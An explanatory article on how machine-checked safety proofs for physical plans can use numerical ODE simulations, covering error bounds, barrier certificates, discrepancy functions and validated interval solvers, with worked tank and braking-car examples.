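# Can machine-checked safety certificates depend on numerical simulations of physics?

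## What a safety certificate for a physical plan claims

A safety certificate for a physical plan, such as a heating schedule or a drone's flight path, is a proof that the plan keeps a described system within stated limits, written in a form that a small trusted program can check. Engineers usually predict what such a plan would do by simulating it, which means that a computer works through the system's equations step by step and produces approximate values. A machine-checked proof can depend on such a simulation, but only if it uses a guaranteed bound on the distance between the computed values and the exact solution. The proof is about the equations, so it covers the real system only as far as the equations describe it.

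Mathematicians already accept proofs of this kind. Soon after 1998, Warwick Tucker proved that the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of the atmosphere, behave chaotically. His proof relied on a program that computed safe bounds on the solutions, and he later found and fixed bugs in the program. In *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, Immler (2018) certified the same computations with a solver that has a machine-checked proof of correctness. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) is closer to safety certification. Its checker tests whether the record of a run by an unverified solver supports a stated safety claim. It accepted 8 of 17 records and rejected 9.

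### The claim, symbol by symbol

The claim has a conditional form:

> For every start state in X, every disturbance in D and every time up to T, the solution under this plan stays in the safe set S.

In symbols, φ(x₀, d, t) ∈ S for all x₀ ∈ X, all d with values in D and all t ∈ [0, T]. Here the flow φ(x₀, d, t) is the state the system reaches at time t if it starts at x₀ under the disturbance d.

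In a domestic hot-water tank, for example, the state is the water temperature. The plan is to run the heater for a day at a constant power that would, on its own, warm the water by 2 °C an hour.

- X is the range of temperatures at which the day may begin, say 54 to 58 °C.
- D is what the plan does not control. Here it is the temperature of the room, which may wander in any manner between 15 and 20 °C.
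- T is 24 hours.
- S is 50 to 65 °C, since the owner wants neither lukewarm water nor scalds.

Each simulation uses one start temperature and one history of the room's temperature. X alone contains infinitely many start temperatures, so even ten thousand runs leave untested temperatures between them. "Every time" also includes the moments between simulation steps, for which the program may have computed nothing. The claim does not cover a day when a window blows open and the room drops to 5 °C, so such a day would not make it false.

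Qian and Platzer write the same sort of claim, without disturbances, as a formula that a machine can process:

x ∈ X ∧ t = 0 → [x′ = p(x), t′ = 1 & t ≤ T] S(x)

The part before the arrow is the condition on the starting state. The square brackets mean "after every evolution that follows these equations while the clock t has not passed T", and S(x) is the safety condition that must hold then.

### From the system to the checked statement

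The equation for the tank is θ′ = −0.05(θ − r) + 2, where θ is the water temperature, r is the room temperature and θ′ is the rate at which θ changes, in degrees per hour. Each hour, the water loses 5% of the difference between its temperature and the room's, and the heater adds 2 degrees. This is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), a rule that gives the rate of change of finitely many quantities over time. In a real tank, the hot water sits on top of the cold, so the temperature varies with height as well as time. Describing this variation takes a partial differential equation (PDE), a rule for quantities that vary over space and time. Engineers use PDEs for heat, airflow and the stresses in a wing.

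For the simple tank, arithmetic is enough to prove the claim without a simulation. At 60 °C, with the room at its warmest, the water loses 2 degrees an hour, which is what the heater supplies, so it cannot rise above 60. At 54 °C, with the room at its coldest, it loses 1.95 degrees an hour, less than the heater supplies, so it cannot fall below 54. Few systems of practical interest are this simple, and for the rest people use a numerical solver, a program that computes approximate solutions.

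The simplest solver assumes that the rate of change stays constant over a short step. With the heater off, the difference y between the water temperature and a steady room temperature follows y′ = −0.05y, with time in hours. Starting from y = 10, one step of an hour gives 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, while the exact value is 10e^(−0.05), about 9.512. After twenty such steps, the solver gives 3.585 and the exact solution is 3.679. With six-minute steps over the same twenty hours, the solver gives 3.670. The remaining difference is discretisation error, which would be present even if the computer's arithmetic were exact.

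Between the tank in the cupboard and a checked theorem there are four links:

| Link | What enters there | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Physical system to equations | Model error | Someone runs a bath; limescale weakens the heater |
| Equations to discretised scheme | Discretisation error | The scheme holds the cooling rate constant for an hour |
| Scheme to finite-precision program | Rounding error | The number 0.05 has no exact binary form, so the computer stores a neighbour |
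| Program to checked statement | No new numerical error, but possibly a wrong statement | Someone types the upper limit as 650 °C |

Mathematics can bound discretisation and rounding error because both are differences between mathematical objects. Model error is the difference between an equation and the physical system it describes, so it can be assessed only by measurement. *Trusting Computations* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2012) gives a machine-checked proof that a short C program computes values close to the exact solution of the PDE for sound waves in one dimension. The paper explicitly leaves out whether that equation fits the physical phenomenon. A certificate can therefore be correct about the solution of the equations but worthless as evidence about the real machine, so a safety argument has to show separately that the computation is accurate and that the equations fit the machine.

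A bound on the two numerical errors is easy to use. Let η be the computed approximation. Qian and Platzer state the accuracy condition as ‖φ(x₀, t) − η(x₀, t)‖ < ε for every x₀ in X and every t in [0, T]. If η also stays inside S and at least ε from its edge, the exact solution must lie inside S. Suppose the computed temperature of the tank peaks at 59.4 °C and the guaranteed bound is 0.5 °C. Then the exact solution stays below 59.9 °C, which is well under the 65 °C limit. If the computed peak were 64.8 °C, the same bound would be too loose and the proof would fail, even though the plan might be safe. Many tools give the bound as an enclosure, a computed set that is guaranteed to contain the exact solution.

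### Who checks the proof, and what remains to trust

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof. Lean, Isabelle/HOL and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best-known examples. They can do this because rules of inference depend only on the form of statements. As Boldo and colleagues explain, "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B" whatever A and B mean, and a computer can check whether the rule was applied correctly.

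Users call tactics, which are programs that search for these steps, rather than writing them all out by hand. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the search in Lean produces an explicit proof object, which then goes to a small component called the kernel. Only the kernel's check determines whether the proof is accepted, so a faulty tactic cannot by itself make a false theorem pass. Kernels can be very small. Boldo and colleagues put the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, at 200 lines.

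A certificate is data that lets a checker confirm a stated claim without trusting the source of the data. Certificates are useful because this allows an unverified solver or an AI to supply them.

Every checked claim depends on a trusted base, which is all the code, hardware and assumptions that must be right for the claim to be true. This base includes the kernel, and kernels have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the argument was invalid and exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers fixed the flaw within days. A second, independently written checker did not share the flaw but had an unrelated bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Kumar showed one proof could exploit both bugs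 at once, so running several checkers lowers the risk but does not remove it.

Making a checker faster can also enlarge the trusted base. Qian and Platzer's Lean checker runs as a compiled program because checking long numerical records inside the kernel would be slow. Anyone who relies on its result also relies on Lean's compiler and runtime (the supporting code that compiled programs use).

The statement being proved is the part most easily overlooked. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean can check only the first. It would accept a valid proof that the tank stays below 650 °C whether or not that is the right limit. The guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, and for these it recommends that someone trustworthy write the statement in a separate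 file. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. For a physical plan, the file would have to contain X, D, T, S and the equations, and a person who understands the plant would have to read it.

### Why a solver's tolerance is not a premise

The tolerance a user sets in an ordinary solver cannot be used as the ε above. A user who asks for ten correct digits may not get them, so a proof cannot assume that accuracy.

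The solver, however, uses the tolerance to limit its estimate of the local error, which is the error made in a single step. SUNDIALS's *Mathematical Considerations* describes how CVODE, an ODE solver in this widely used library, does this. CVODE first predicts each new value by extrapolating from earlier ones, then corrects the prediction using the equation. It multiplies the difference between the two values by a known constant to estimate the local error. If the estimate exceeds the tolerance, CVODE discards the step and tries a shorter one. SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, likewise keeps its estimates of the local error below a limit set by the user's tolerances.

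The estimate comes from a formula for the error of one step,

LTE = C h^(q+1) y^(q+1) + O(h^(q+2)),

where h is the length of the step, q the order of the method, C a constant and y^(q+1), in the first term, the (q+1)-th derivative of the solution. The O term stands for everything that shrinks faster than the first term as the steps get shorter. The solver drops it. For short enough steps that does little harm, but the formula does not tell anyone how short is short enough. If someone opens the hot tap for one minute and the solver happens to evaluate the equation only before and after, prediction and correction agree beautifully and both are wrong.

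Even if we knew the exact error of each step, we couldn't calculate the total error without knowing how the equation magnifies or shrinks earlier errors. Suppose each of 100 steps adds an error of one millionth, always in the same direction. If the equation doubles the gap between neighbouring solutions every ten steps, the earliest error grows almost a thousandfold by the end, and the total is about 0.014. If the equation halves the gap every ten steps instead, the total is about 0.000015, though the tolerance could be the same in both cases.

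John Weeks, a developer of graphing software, encountered this problem with a very simple equation. Weeks (2026), *Trying to understand error control*, a message to the SUNDIALS mailing list, uses y′ = −0.05y with a start value of 10, the same as the cooling water above. Weeks set both tolerances to 10⁻¹⁰ and compared CVODE's output with the exact solution at 100 points. The relative errors were noticeably larger than 10⁻¹⁰. Daniel Reynolds, a mathematician who answered for SUNDIALS, considered the result entirely reasonable because the error stayed below 10⁻⁹. Reynolds explained that the tolerances set a target for the estimated error of each step, and that these errors can compound or cancel over a whole run. Weeks had hoped to compute a limit for the total error and concluded that a test might have to rely on experience instead.

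A simulation's error can exceed the requested tolerance by enough to change a safety verdict. *Understanding Tolerances in Ordinary Differential Equation Solvers* (Hosea, 2024) gives an example. Hosea, a numerical analyst at the company behind MATLAB, built a system of two equations with a known exact solution and solved it with the default tolerances. At time 5, the computed value of the second quantity was 0.8764, while the exact value was 0.8676. If safety had required at least 0.87 at that time, the plan would have passed in simulation but failed under the exact solution. With a relative tolerance of 5 × 10⁻⁹, the error fell to about 10⁻⁹, which is within the tolerance. Hosea could tell which run had met its tolerance only because the exact solution was known, which is not the case for a real plan.

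The usual remedy is to be cautious with tolerances. SUNDIALS's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests, as a rule of thumb, setting them a hundred times tighter than the accuracy wanted and then varying them to see how much the answer changes. This is sensible engineering advice, but a proof cannot use it, because no theorem guarantees that a factor of a hundred is enough for the equation at hand.

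A good record on tests does not turn an estimate into a bound either. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) audited the five best entries in a public competition for fast matrix routines, including at least one built with AI coding agents. All five had passed every accuracy test in the competition. On 1,050 further test cases from the organisers' own generator, the winner failed 155 times, and each of the other four failed at least three times. The slower baseline routine passed all 1,050, which is reassuring, but this is still a test result, whereas an error bound covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, as Fountoulakis and colleagues point out.

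Getting such a bound for an ODE requires two limits that an ordinary solver doesn't supply, one on the term dropped at every step and one on how far the equation can magnify the errors already made. Both need theorems, and machine checking requires those theorems in a form that a proof assistant accepts. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched the roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, and found 13 on the finite precision, conditioning, stability or convergence of numerical methods.

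## Choosing what the proof takes from a simulation

A safety proof does not always need an error bound from a simulation, and some proofs need no simulation at all. Engineers have five ways to support the claim, listed here from the least dependence on simulation to the most:

- No simulation. Someone finds a function of the state which shows, from the equations alone, that the system cannot reach an unsafe state. The result can hold for all time and contains no discretisation error.
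- Simulation as a source of guesses. Ordinary runs suggest such a function, and a separate solver proves that it works. This helps when the function is hard to find by hand, and any simulator will do.
- Simulated runs plus a sensitivity bound. A theorem limits how far neighbouring solutions can separate, so each run covers a whole neighbourhood of start states. Nobody has to find a special function for the safe region.
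- Full enclosures. The program computes with sets of states instead of single states. This can take a lot of computation but needs little insight into the system.
- Sampled runs. Someone draws start states at random, simulates each one and infers a probability of failure. This works even when nobody can read the simulator's equations, but it supports a weaker claim.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function B is a function of the state whose sign separates safe from unsafe states and which the dynamics cannot carry across zero. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed it as a way to avoid computing the reachable set, which contains all the states a system can reach from given starting states within a given time. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) gives a strict form of the conditions for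 a system x′ = f(x):

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every start state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

The product in the last condition, called the Lie derivative, is the rate at which B changes along the solution through x. We can compute it without solving the equation, by differentiating B and substituting the equation's right-hand side. If there are disturbances, the condition must hold for every value they can take.

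These conditions imply safety for all time. Suppose a solution starts with B ≤ 0 and B is positive at some later time. Since B changes continuously, there is a last moment before that time when B = 0. B is positive just after this moment, so it cannot be decreasing there, but the condition on the Lie derivative requires it to decrease. So B never becomes positive, and the solution never reaches an unsafe state. *HHLPy* (2022), which presents a tool for verifying programs that interact with physical processes, justifies its barrier rule by the same contradiction.

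For the upper limit of the hot-water tank, B(θ) = θ − 61 works as a certificate. It is negative for starting temperatures between 54 and 58 °C and positive above 65 °C. At 61 °C, with the room at its warmest, the tank's temperature changes at −0.05 × 41 + 2 = −0.05 degrees an hour, so B is falling. The certificate holds for any length of time, however the room's temperature varies between 15 and 20 °C.

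The inequality must be strict if it is required only where B = 0. Prajna and Jadbabaie's main theorem for continuous systems requires only that the rate be at most zero there, and it fails for x′ = 1 and B = x³, with a start at x = −1 and unsafe states from x = 1 upwards. B is zero only at x = 0, where its rate of change, 3x², is also zero. All the conditions hold, yet the system reaches the unsafe set after two seconds. The paper also has a sound version, which requires a rate of at most zero at every state. Errors like this are a good reason to have a machine check that the conditions imply safety, as well as that they hold. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that each set of conditions they use implies the property they want.

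### A braking car

Let x be the position of a braking car, v its speed and b its constant deceleration, so that x′ = v and v′ = −b. The quantity x + v²/(2b) changes at the rate v + (v/b)(−b) = 0, so it stays constant until the car stops. At that point v is zero and the quantity equals x, so its value when braking starts is the position where the car will stop.

Suppose the car starts braking at x = 0 from 12 m/s, with b = 4 m/s², and an obstacle stands at x = 20 m. The car stops at 144/8 = 18 m, 2 m short of the obstacle. This calculation is a complete safety proof and uses no time steps or approximate values.

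Differential dynamic logic, the language of Qian and Platzer's reachability formula, has rules for checking such arguments. *Pegasus* (Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues, 2020) gives the main safety rule, which requires a set I that contains all the start states, lies inside the safe set, and is invariant, meaning that no solution starting in I ever leaves it. For the car, I is the set of states with x + v²/8 = 18. It contains the start, since 144/8 = 18, and every state in it has x ≤ 18.

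That leaves the invariance. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains the rule for it, known as dI, for differential invariant. To show that an equation between two expressions stays true, differentiate both sides, replace x′ and v′ with the right-hand sides of the differential equations, and check that the results agree. If c is the stopping position, the car's equation without fractions is

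2bx = 2bc − v².

Differentiating gives 2bx′ = −2vv′, and substituting gives 2bv = 2vb, which is true. Platzer does the same calculation for a bouncing ball in flight, with gravity in place of b. The equations are identical because a braking car slows down just as a ball thrown upwards does.

The rule also works for inequalities, which helps because nobody knows a car's braking rate exactly. Suppose the braking rate b may vary during the stop but is always at least b₀. Then x + v²/(2b₀) changes at the rate v(1 − b/b₀), which is never positive while the car moves forward. With b₀ = 3.7, the car stops within 144/7.4 ≈ 19.5 m, so one certificate covers every braking rate from 3.7 upwards. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) treats a train this way, using the lowest braking rate that its assumptions guarantee.

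If the road is wet and b is 3.5, the car needs 144/7 ≈ 20.6 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. The certificate for b = 4 no longer applies, and neither does the one for b ≥ 3.7, because their premises about the brakes are false. Every step of both proofs is still valid, and there is no numerical error.

Leaving something out of the model does similar damage. A real controller decides at intervals, and until its next decision the car may still be speeding up. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) gives a condition that allows for this. With an interval T and a greatest acceleration a, the distance to the obstacle must be at least

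vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

For the car with b = 4 m/s², a = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, this comes to 19.8 m, which still fits. At T = 0.2 s it is 21.7 m, and the controller must brake at once.

### Letting simulations suggest the certificate

For a large class of systems, a computer can check a candidate invariant mechanically. Platzer and Tan proved in *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (2018) that differential dynamic logic can be used to prove or disprove every candidate invariant written in real arithmetic, although this may take impractically long. Finding a candidate is harder. For the car, we can get one from school physics. For most systems nobody knows a suitable formula, and simulation can help find one.

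*Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Ratschan, 2017) describes such a search. The user chooses a template, for example a quadratic polynomial with unknown coefficients. The program simulates the system from several states and looks for coefficients that make B negative at the sampled start states and positive at the sampled unsafe ones, without B going from negative to positive along any simulated run. Among the coefficients that fit, it selects those with the widest margin. It then looks for a state that violates the real barrier conditions, and if it finds one, it simulates from there and tries again. When it finds no more violations, a rigorous solver checks the conditions over the whole region.

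Ratschan's simulations came from CVODE, the solver whose tolerance cannot serve as a premise in a proof, but this proof does not need it as one. In one of the eight test systems, a variable x₁ has x₁′ = 1 and starts between 9 and 10, and the unsafe states have x₁ between −10 and −9. The search returned B = 0.12774317671 − x₁. Any constant between −9 and 9 would have worked, so an imprecise simulation would have done no harm. If an error had been large enough to spoil the candidate, the final check would have failed, so the error could not have produced a false proof.

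The final check was also fast, with the solver confirming each of the eight barriers in at most 0.41 seconds. For the largest system, with nine variables, the program spent over 22 minutes finding a candidate and 0.01 seconds verifying it.

The same division of labour works when a neural network is part of the system. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues studied a simple model of a car that a neural network steers along a path. They used MATLAB simulations to find a function W that decreases along solutions, then chose a level ℓ so that B = W − ℓ separated the start states from the unsafe ones. A Lyapunov function, the usual tool for proving stability, is positive away from a resting point and never increases along solutions, and a level set of one often makes a good barrier.

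The solver dReal then searched for any state that violated the conditions. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which looks for values that satisfy a formula. If it reports that no violating state exists, the conditions hold everywhere. The method worked on networks of a thousand neurons. Tuncali and colleagues noticed that MATLAB and dReal might compute the network's exponential functions slightly differently. They treated the MATLAB version as an approximation used only to generate candidates, and their trusted base includes the assumption that the network in the car matches the formula given to dReal.

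A numerical candidate for an invariant can look convincing and still be wrong. Sogokon and colleagues show one that appears to keep the solutions away from the unsafe states, but a wider view of the same picture shows states escaping from it. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, checks every candidate from their generator, Pegasus, so errors in Pegasus can only waste time. Platzer says the part of KeYmaera X that must be correct is under 2,000 lines. KeYmaera X also calls Mathematica or Z3 to settle questions of real arithmetic, and anyone who relies on their answers has to trust those programs too.

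In a system built by Cao and colleagues, a language model proposes a barrier or Lyapunov function, a quick test on sampled states rejects the obviously wrong candidates, and SMT solvers or Lean must then prove every condition. The system found verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems (77%), compared with 60% when the model had a single attempt without feedback. SMT solvers alone left 22 of those 81 unresolved. In one example, a condition contained a cosine over an unbounded region, and the only solver that could handle such a condition failed to resolve it within the 30-second limit. A model then wrote a Lean proof, which succeeded on the third attempt. The other three conditions in that example were verified only by the SMT solvers, and Lean's kernel doesn't check their results, so those solvers are part of the trusted base.

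SMT solvers can also return inconclusive answers. When dReal returns "δ-sat", it has found values that satisfy a slightly loosened version of the query. The original condition may be true or false, and Cao and colleagues send such cases to Lean.

The certificate can itself be a neural network, trained until it appears to satisfy the conditions. The conditions on B are the same as before, but proving them is harder because the solver has to bound the output and slope of a network over a whole region, instead of those of a short polynomial. Nora Ammann, who directs a research programme on AI-assisted verification at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, argues in *Safeguarded AI* that neural certificates extend the approach to systems for which nobody could write a certificate by hand, with AI searching for the certificate and a small trusted checker verifying it.

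A failed search does not show that the plan is unsafe. Ratschan proved in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) that, under certain assumptions, every system that is safe with some margin has a barrier function. The search may miss that function because it does not fit the user's template.

### Covering many starts with finitely many runs

Without a barrier, a proof can use the runs themselves, provided that something is known about the solutions between them. A discrepancy function supplies this. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, define it as a function β with

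‖φ(x, t) − φ(x′, t)‖ ≤ β(x, x′, t)

for any two start states x and x′, where β shrinks to zero as x′ approaches x. (Here x′ is a second start state, not a derivative.)

If the tank starts two days at different water temperatures but the room temperatures are the same, the gap between the two water temperatures shrinks by the factor e^(−0.05t), with t in hours. Every solution that starts between 54 and 58 °C therefore begins within 2 °C of a single run from 56 °C and ends the day within 0.6 °C of it. Differences in room temperature add to the gap. If the run assumes a constant room temperature of 17.5 °C, and the real room stays within 2.5 °C of that, the gap is at most 2e^(−0.05t) + 2.5(1 − e^(−0.05t)). Applying this bound to the exact solution from 56 °C shows that the water stays between 54 and 60 °C all day, for every start from 54 to 58 °C and every room history within that range.

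The general algorithm covers the start set with balls, simulates from the centre of each, and widens every run into a tube by the discrepancy. If the tube doesn't touch the unsafe set, that ball is finished. If part of the run itself lies wholly inside the unsafe set, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the ball into smaller ones and repeats. Fan and Mitra proved that a verdict of "safe" is always right, and that the algorithm will eventually reach it if the reachable states keep some distance from the unsafe ones. This can take a long time, because halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by about two for each state variable, or about 64 for a system with six.

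A proof of this kind has to establish four things:

- The balls cover the whole start set.
- The discrepancy function really does bound the separation.
- Each run has a guaranteed error bound, including at the times between its steps.
- The widened tubes avoid the unsafe set.

The proof must account for the numerical error in the simulation runs. Fan and Mitra define a simulation more strictly than most engineers do, as a sequence of small sets that each contain the exact solution at a given time. Between consecutive times, the solution stays in the smallest convex region containing both sets. Fan and Mitra name CAPD and VNODE-LP as libraries that compute such sequences. An ordinary CVODE run would leave a gap in the proof because it doesn't provide sets guaranteed to contain the solution. *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) applies the method to electronic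 circuits, and its algorithm likewise includes the precision of each simulation as an explicit parameter.

The method's success depends largely on the quality of the discrepancy function. If f has a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much f can change between neighbouring states, the gap grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt). For the tank, L is 0.05, so the bound for an initial gap of 2 °C is 6.6 °C after a day and 22 °C after two, although the real gap shrinks. According to *Proving Abstractions of Dynamical Systems through Numerical Simulations* (2014), a program can find better functions automatically for linear systems. For nonlinear systems, earlier versions of the method relied on the user to supply one.

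Fan and Mitra introduced a way to compute it along each run. For every time step, they use the Lipschitz constant to find a rough region containing the neighbouring solutions. Within that region, they bound the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. This bound, r, limits how fast the gap between solutions can grow in any direction, so a step of length τ multiplies the gap by at most e^(rτ). For the tank, r is −0.05, so the method would show that the solutions draw together.

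A full enclosure needs no separate discrepancy function. It starts from the whole set X, or a piece of it, and carries a set forward in time, often as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval bounding its distance from the exact solution. The software is intricate, and Qian and Platzer found bugs in two such tools that could produce false enclosures, which is a reason to check the output independently. A proof can also combine enclosures with invariants. *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) shows that, for linear equations, a sufficiently accurate approximation from an untrusted program can always be proved accurate using differential invariants.

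### What sampled runs can guarantee

Suppose someone draws 1,000 start states independently from a stated distribution, simulates each one, and sees no failure. If the probability of failure were 0.3% or more, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 runs would be at most 0.997^1000, just under 5%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. The runs must also be fresh, because a plan tuned on the same 1,000 cases will do well on them.

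This is a statement about a distribution inside a simulator. Suppose the simulator draws the car's braking rate evenly from 3.9 to 4.1 m/s². Every run stops within 18.5 m, and no number of runs would reveal the crash at 3.5 m/s². Suppose instead that a rate of 3.5 comes up once in 10,000 draws. A test of 1,000 runs then has about a 90% chance of missing it. It would be true that fewer than 0.3% of stops fail, even though some do. Sampling also doesn't remove the simulator's numerical error. If that error puts a value on the wrong side of a limit, as in Hosea's example, every sample can share the mistake.

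A bound for all cases doesn't require a probability distribution. It holds for every start state in X, however rare, even if an opponent chooses the disturbance.

Several methods look like proofs but include a statistical step. *DRYVR* (2017) learns discrepancy functions from simulation runs instead of deriving them from the equations, so it can handle simulators whose equations nobody can read. With more than 20 training runs, the learned bound held at over 99.9% of test points. A proof for all cases could not use that bound, because the points where it fails may be near the unsafe set. *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2019) computes barrier functions whose guarantee covers unlimited time, but only with a given error probability and confidence level.

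An ordinary proof can also bound a probability. In *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas use a barrier function to prove an upper limit on the probability that a system reaches the unsafe set. The system's equations contain randomness, such as gusts of wind with known statistics. The limit follows from these equations rather than from samples, so it has no confidence level.

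### Which option suits which system

| System | What the proof can rest on | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Few equations and a known conserved or decreasing quantity, such as a braking car | A barrier function or differential invariant, without simulation | The conditions on the function, from the equations |
| Known equations but no obvious barrier, and a claim for unlimited time, such as a car steered by a neural network | A barrier or Lyapunov function suggested by simulation | The same conditions, for the suggested function |
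| Solutions that draw together or separate slowly, and few state variables, such as the tank | Simulated runs and a discrepancy function | The cover of the start set, the discrepancy, the error of each run, and the distance of the tubes from the unsafe set |
| Known equations, a fixed end time, and limits that change during the plan, such as a drone's timed flight path | A full enclosure | That each set contains every exact solution, and that no set touches the unsafe states |
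| A simulator without readable equations, where a known rate of failure is acceptable | Fresh random samples | That the samples are independent draws from the stated distribution; the result is a probability in the simulator |

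## Computing guaranteed bounds on the solution of an ODE

Programs that compute full enclosures are called validated solvers. Like ordinary solvers, they work in steps, but each step has two parts. The solver first finds a rough region that the solutions cannot leave during the step. It then uses this region to bound the error term that an ordinary solver drops. According to *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025), all validated methods for ODEs appear to alternate these two operations.

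### Intervals and outward rounding

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that contains it. The rules follow from the worst cases:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

If the water in the tank is between 54 and 58 °C and the room is between 15 and 20 °C, the difference is between 34 and 43 degrees. The water loses 5% of that difference an hour, so it cools by between 1.7 and 2.15 degrees an hour, and this one calculation covers every combination of temperatures in those ranges.

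A computer cannot store most interval endpoints exactly, so it rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. This outward rounding keeps the rounding error inside the interval. *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) uses it in a proof about the Lorenz equations to avoid tracking how rounding errors build up over the computation. A single ordinary number in the program can break the guarantee, because no interval covers its rounding error. *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems* (Hénot and Takayasu, 2026) uses a library that marks a result as "not guaranteed" when a calculation mixes intervals with ordinary numbers that the programmer has not declared exact.

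Interval arithmetic also doesn't track how one quantity depends on another. *Verified Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems* (Immler, 2015) gives the example of x − x, which evaluates to [−2, 2] when x lies in [−1, 1]. The cooling tank's temperature difference y follows y′ = −0.05y, so the simplest solver computes y − 0.05y for a one-hour step. For y in [9, 10], interval arithmetic gives [8.5, 9.55], and the width grows from 1 to 1.05. If the expression is written as 0.95y, the result is [8.55, 9.5], and the width shrinks to 0.95. After twenty steps, the width is 2.65 with the first form and 0.36 with the second.

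### One step for the cooling tank

Suppose y starts at exactly 10 and the step lasts an hour. The solver tries C = [9.4, 10.1] as a bound on y during the step. For any y in C, the rate −0.05y lies between −0.505 and −0.47. If y stays in C, it changes by an amount in [−0.505, 0] over any time up to an hour, so it stays in [9.495, 10]. This range lies inside C, which proves that the solution exists for the whole hour and stays in [9.495, 10], for reasons explained below.

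The rough region now makes it possible to bound the dropped term. Taylor's theorem gives

y(1) = y(0) + y′(0) + ½y″(s)

for some unknown time s within the hour. An ordinary solver keeps the first two terms, which add up to 9.5. Since y″ = 0.0025y and y(s) is in [9.495, 10], the third term lies between 0.0118 and 0.0125. So y(1) lies in [9.5118, 9.5125], and the exact value is about 9.5123. The next step starts from this interval, so the solver has to work with sets even when the start is a single point.

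Real solvers keep more terms. For a system x′ = f(x), Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, use

x(h) ∈ x₀ + h f^[1](x₀) + … + h^(k−1) f^[k−1](x₀) + h^k f^[k](F),

where f^[i] is the i-th Taylor coefficient of the solution, worked out from f, and F is the rough region. Zhang and Yap set k to 20. Only the last term needs the whole region, and for short steps the factor h^k makes it very small.

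The same test works with a range of starting states and with disturbances. In an example with the heater on, the water starts anywhere in [54, 58] and the room temperature varies within [15, 20]. If we guess that the water stays in [53, 59] for an hour, its rate of change lies in [−0.2, 0.35]. The water temperature therefore stays in [53.8, 58.35] throughout the hour, which is inside the guess.

### The Picard operator

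The test rests on an operation on curves. For a system x′ = p(x) and a start state z, the Picard operator takes a candidate curve f and returns

(P_z f)(t) = z + ∫₀ᵗ p(f(s)) ds.

The new curve starts at z, and its slope at each time s is the slope the equation prescribes at f(s). If f is a fixed point, meaning that the operator returns it unchanged, then f starts at z and has the prescribed slope everywhere, so it is a solution. Every solution is also a fixed point.

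If the operator maps every continuous curve in a tube around an approximate solution to a curve in the same tube, then it leaves at least one of them fixed. This follows from Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which extends to sets of curves the fact that the graph of a continuous function from [0, 1] into [0, 1] must meet the diagonal. The theorem requires the set of curves to be closed and convex, which it is for a tube of this kind. It also requires the returned curves not to oscillate too wildly, which holds because p is bounded on the tube and so limits their slopes. The fixed curve is a solution inside the tube, and if p is a polynomial, no other solution starts at z.

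A more elementary argument works if the returned curves lie strictly inside the tube. Suppose the solution reached the tube's edge for the first time at some point during the step. Up to that time it was in the tube, so the operator must return a curve strictly inside the tube. But the operator returns the solution itself, which is at the edge at that time, and this is a contradiction. The solution therefore never reaches the edge, and because the tube is bounded, the solution cannot grow without bound during the step.

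### A worked step for x′ = x²

Qian and Platzer work through a step for x′ = x², with starts z in [1, 5/4] and a duration of 1/8. The exact solution is z/(1 − zt), so a solution that starts at 5/4 goes to infinity at t = 0.8. A validated solver does not know this formula. It proposes the polynomial

r(z, t) = z + z²t

with remainder I = [−1/8, 1/8]. Together they form a Taylor model, and the claim is that every exact solution stays within 1/8 of r.

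To test the claim, take any curve f = r + e whose deviation e stays in I. Its slope under the operator is

f² = r² + 2re + e².

On the given ranges, r lies between 1 and 3/2, so 2re is in [−3/8, 3/8] and e² is in [0, 1/64]. Their sum lies in J = [−3/8, 25/64].

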